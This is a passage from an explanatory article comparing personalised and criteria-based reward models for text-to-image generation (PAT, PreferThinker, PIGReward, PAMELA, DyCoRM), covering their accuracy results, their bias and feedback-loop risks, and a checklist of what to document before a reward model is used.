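Suppose the only two dimensions are cheerfulness and grit. The smiling doctor scores (2, 0) and the tired one (0.5, 1.5). With the shared weights (1, 0.2), the smiling doctor wins by 2.0 to 0.8. For a user with deviations of (−1.5, 0.8), the weights become (−0.5, 1.0), and the tired doctor wins by 1.25 to −1.0.

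Other methods describe the user's taste in words. *PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to infer a profile from images the user liked and disliked, then score new images against it. The profile covers art style, colour, detail, art medium and saturation, which 100 participants voted the most important of 15 visual elements. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) describes PIGReward, which writes an explanation for each of a user's past choices and derives criteria for that user from the explanations.

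In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with 15 people rating each image. Their predictor, PAMELA, models a new user's taste as a blend of the tastes it learned from earlier users who liked similar pictures. It also uses personal details such as age, gender and education.

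The table shows how often each personal model predicted which of two images a user preferred, alongside the same figure for a model that applies one standard to everyone. The rows are not comparable with each other because the tests behind them differ too much.

| Personal model | Test | Personal | One standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 past choices | 77.1% | 69.3% (same design, shared weights) |
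| PreferThinker | 894 user samples from Pick-a-Pic | 65.7% | 67.9% (PickScore) |
| PIGReward | PIGBench, with records from 75 users | 84.9% | 67.9% (UnifiedReward) |
| PAMELA | 27 new users | 66.3% | 64.3% (HPSv3) |

PAT's result is the best evidence that personal weights help, because the comparison keeps the rest of the design the same. PAMELA's gain of two points is much smaller, and part of it may come from training on newer images.

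PreferThinker's result on real people is disappointing compared with the 96.4% and 92.8% it scored on simulated users it hadn't seen in training. The team had generated the simulated users' images from written profiles, so that test mainly showed that the model could recover those profiles. Xu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences, but each label is one user's own choice. A more likely reason is that real choices also depend on content, mood and visible faults, which the profile leaves out. PickScore also had an advantage because it was trained on Pick-a-Pic.

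PIGReward did well on images chosen to divide people. Lee and colleagues generated four quite different pictures from each vague prompt and removed sets that seemed unlikely to split opinion. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 106 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about seven points. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward reached 63.8% accuracy. Its accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices grew from one to eight.

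Personal scores can also improve the generated images. PAT used its rewards to adjust the starting noise, and the resulting images won 63% of comparisons with the ordinary generator's. A reward model that wasn't personalised might have produced some of that gain. Maerten and colleagues used a better control, images optimised for other users, and found that people preferred the images optimised for them.

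A personal reward model may reinforce the taste it has already learned. Suppose someone chooses bright pictures 60% of the time, depending on what they need. A system that always delivers the highest-scoring image will show them only bright ones, so their later choices can't reveal when they wanted a dark one. Testing the model on past choices won't detect this, because those choices were made from the same narrow range of images. Regularly including an image picked by a different scoring function would provide new evidence of what the person wants, and a reset button would help people whose tastes have changed.

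Personal models can also learn preferences that a developer may not want to apply. If a user has mostly picked pictures of White people, the model may start to show only White doctors. Using age or gender as an input carries a similar risk, since two users with identical past choices could get different pictures.

### Choosing criteria for each prompt

People also judge images differently depending on the task. A poster needs readable text, while an illustration for a story may depend on a character's expression. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that first writes criteria for a prompt and a pair of images, then compares the images on each one. Unlike most rubric rewards, it covers taste as well as requirements stated in the prompt.

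To make the training data, one annotator proposed five criteria for each pair of images, and others edited the list until three annotators in a row accepted it. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. This produced 94,572 criteria for 23,378 pairs, about four per pair.

| Comparison | DyCoRM | GPT-5 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one criterion | 69.7% | 58.8% | 51.1% |
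| On several criteria | 66.2% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Overall preference | 79.1% | 65.5% | 73.2% |

DyCoRM's lead over HPSv3 is largest when the test specifies a criterion. HPSv3 is at a disadvantage in that comparison because it has no input for criteria, so the team added them to the prompt. When the team removed the training stage that teaches DyCoRM to write criteria, its accuracy on a single criterion fell only to 67.2%, so most of the advantage comes from learning to compare images on a given criterion.

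In a study with 100 prompts, five expert annotators ranked the images DyCoRM selected above those selected by HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward. Users can also supply their own criteria, so DyCoRM doesn't need a history of their past choices. Someone who wants the tired doctor could ask for "visible exhaustion" and get the image that best shows it.

When users don't supply criteria, the model's scores can again reflect majority taste. The model might select "facial expression" as a criterion and then score a smiling face higher because most annotators preferred it. Qian and colleagues also kept only labels on which more than 70% of annotators agreed, or more than 80% for the test data. Their data therefore show how criteria vary between tasks, but contain little about how people differ on the same criterion.

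### What to document before using a reward model

Taylor and colleagues had to reconstruct how LAION made its predictor. A developer can spare others that work by recording the following:

1. **Purpose.** State whether the score will filter, compare, train or select, and for which kinds of image and prompt. List the uses that nobody has tested.
2. **People.** Describe who made the judgements, how the team recruited and screened them, and how they differ from the expected users.
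3. **Question.** Print the exact instructions, including which criterion wins when two conflict.
4. **Disagreement.** Give the number of judgements per pair and the share of pairs removed. Where privacy allows, release each annotator's choices, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends.
5. **Accuracy.** Report agreement with people on images from current generators, next to people's agreement with each other.
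6. **Matched images.** Report score gaps by race, gender, age and attractiveness for each type of prompt. Include prompts that explicitly ask for an unusual mood or look.
7. **Optimisation.** Show how the people, styles and colours change under best-of-N and after training, using the same prompts and starting noise.
8. **Corrections.** Name the attribute, the definition of neutral, the images used to fit the correction and the prompts that switch it off. Then repeat the matched-image audit by Magid and colleagues on the corrected score, including attributes that the correction didn't target.
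9. **Review.** Name who can change or withdraw the model, and set a date for repeating the tests.
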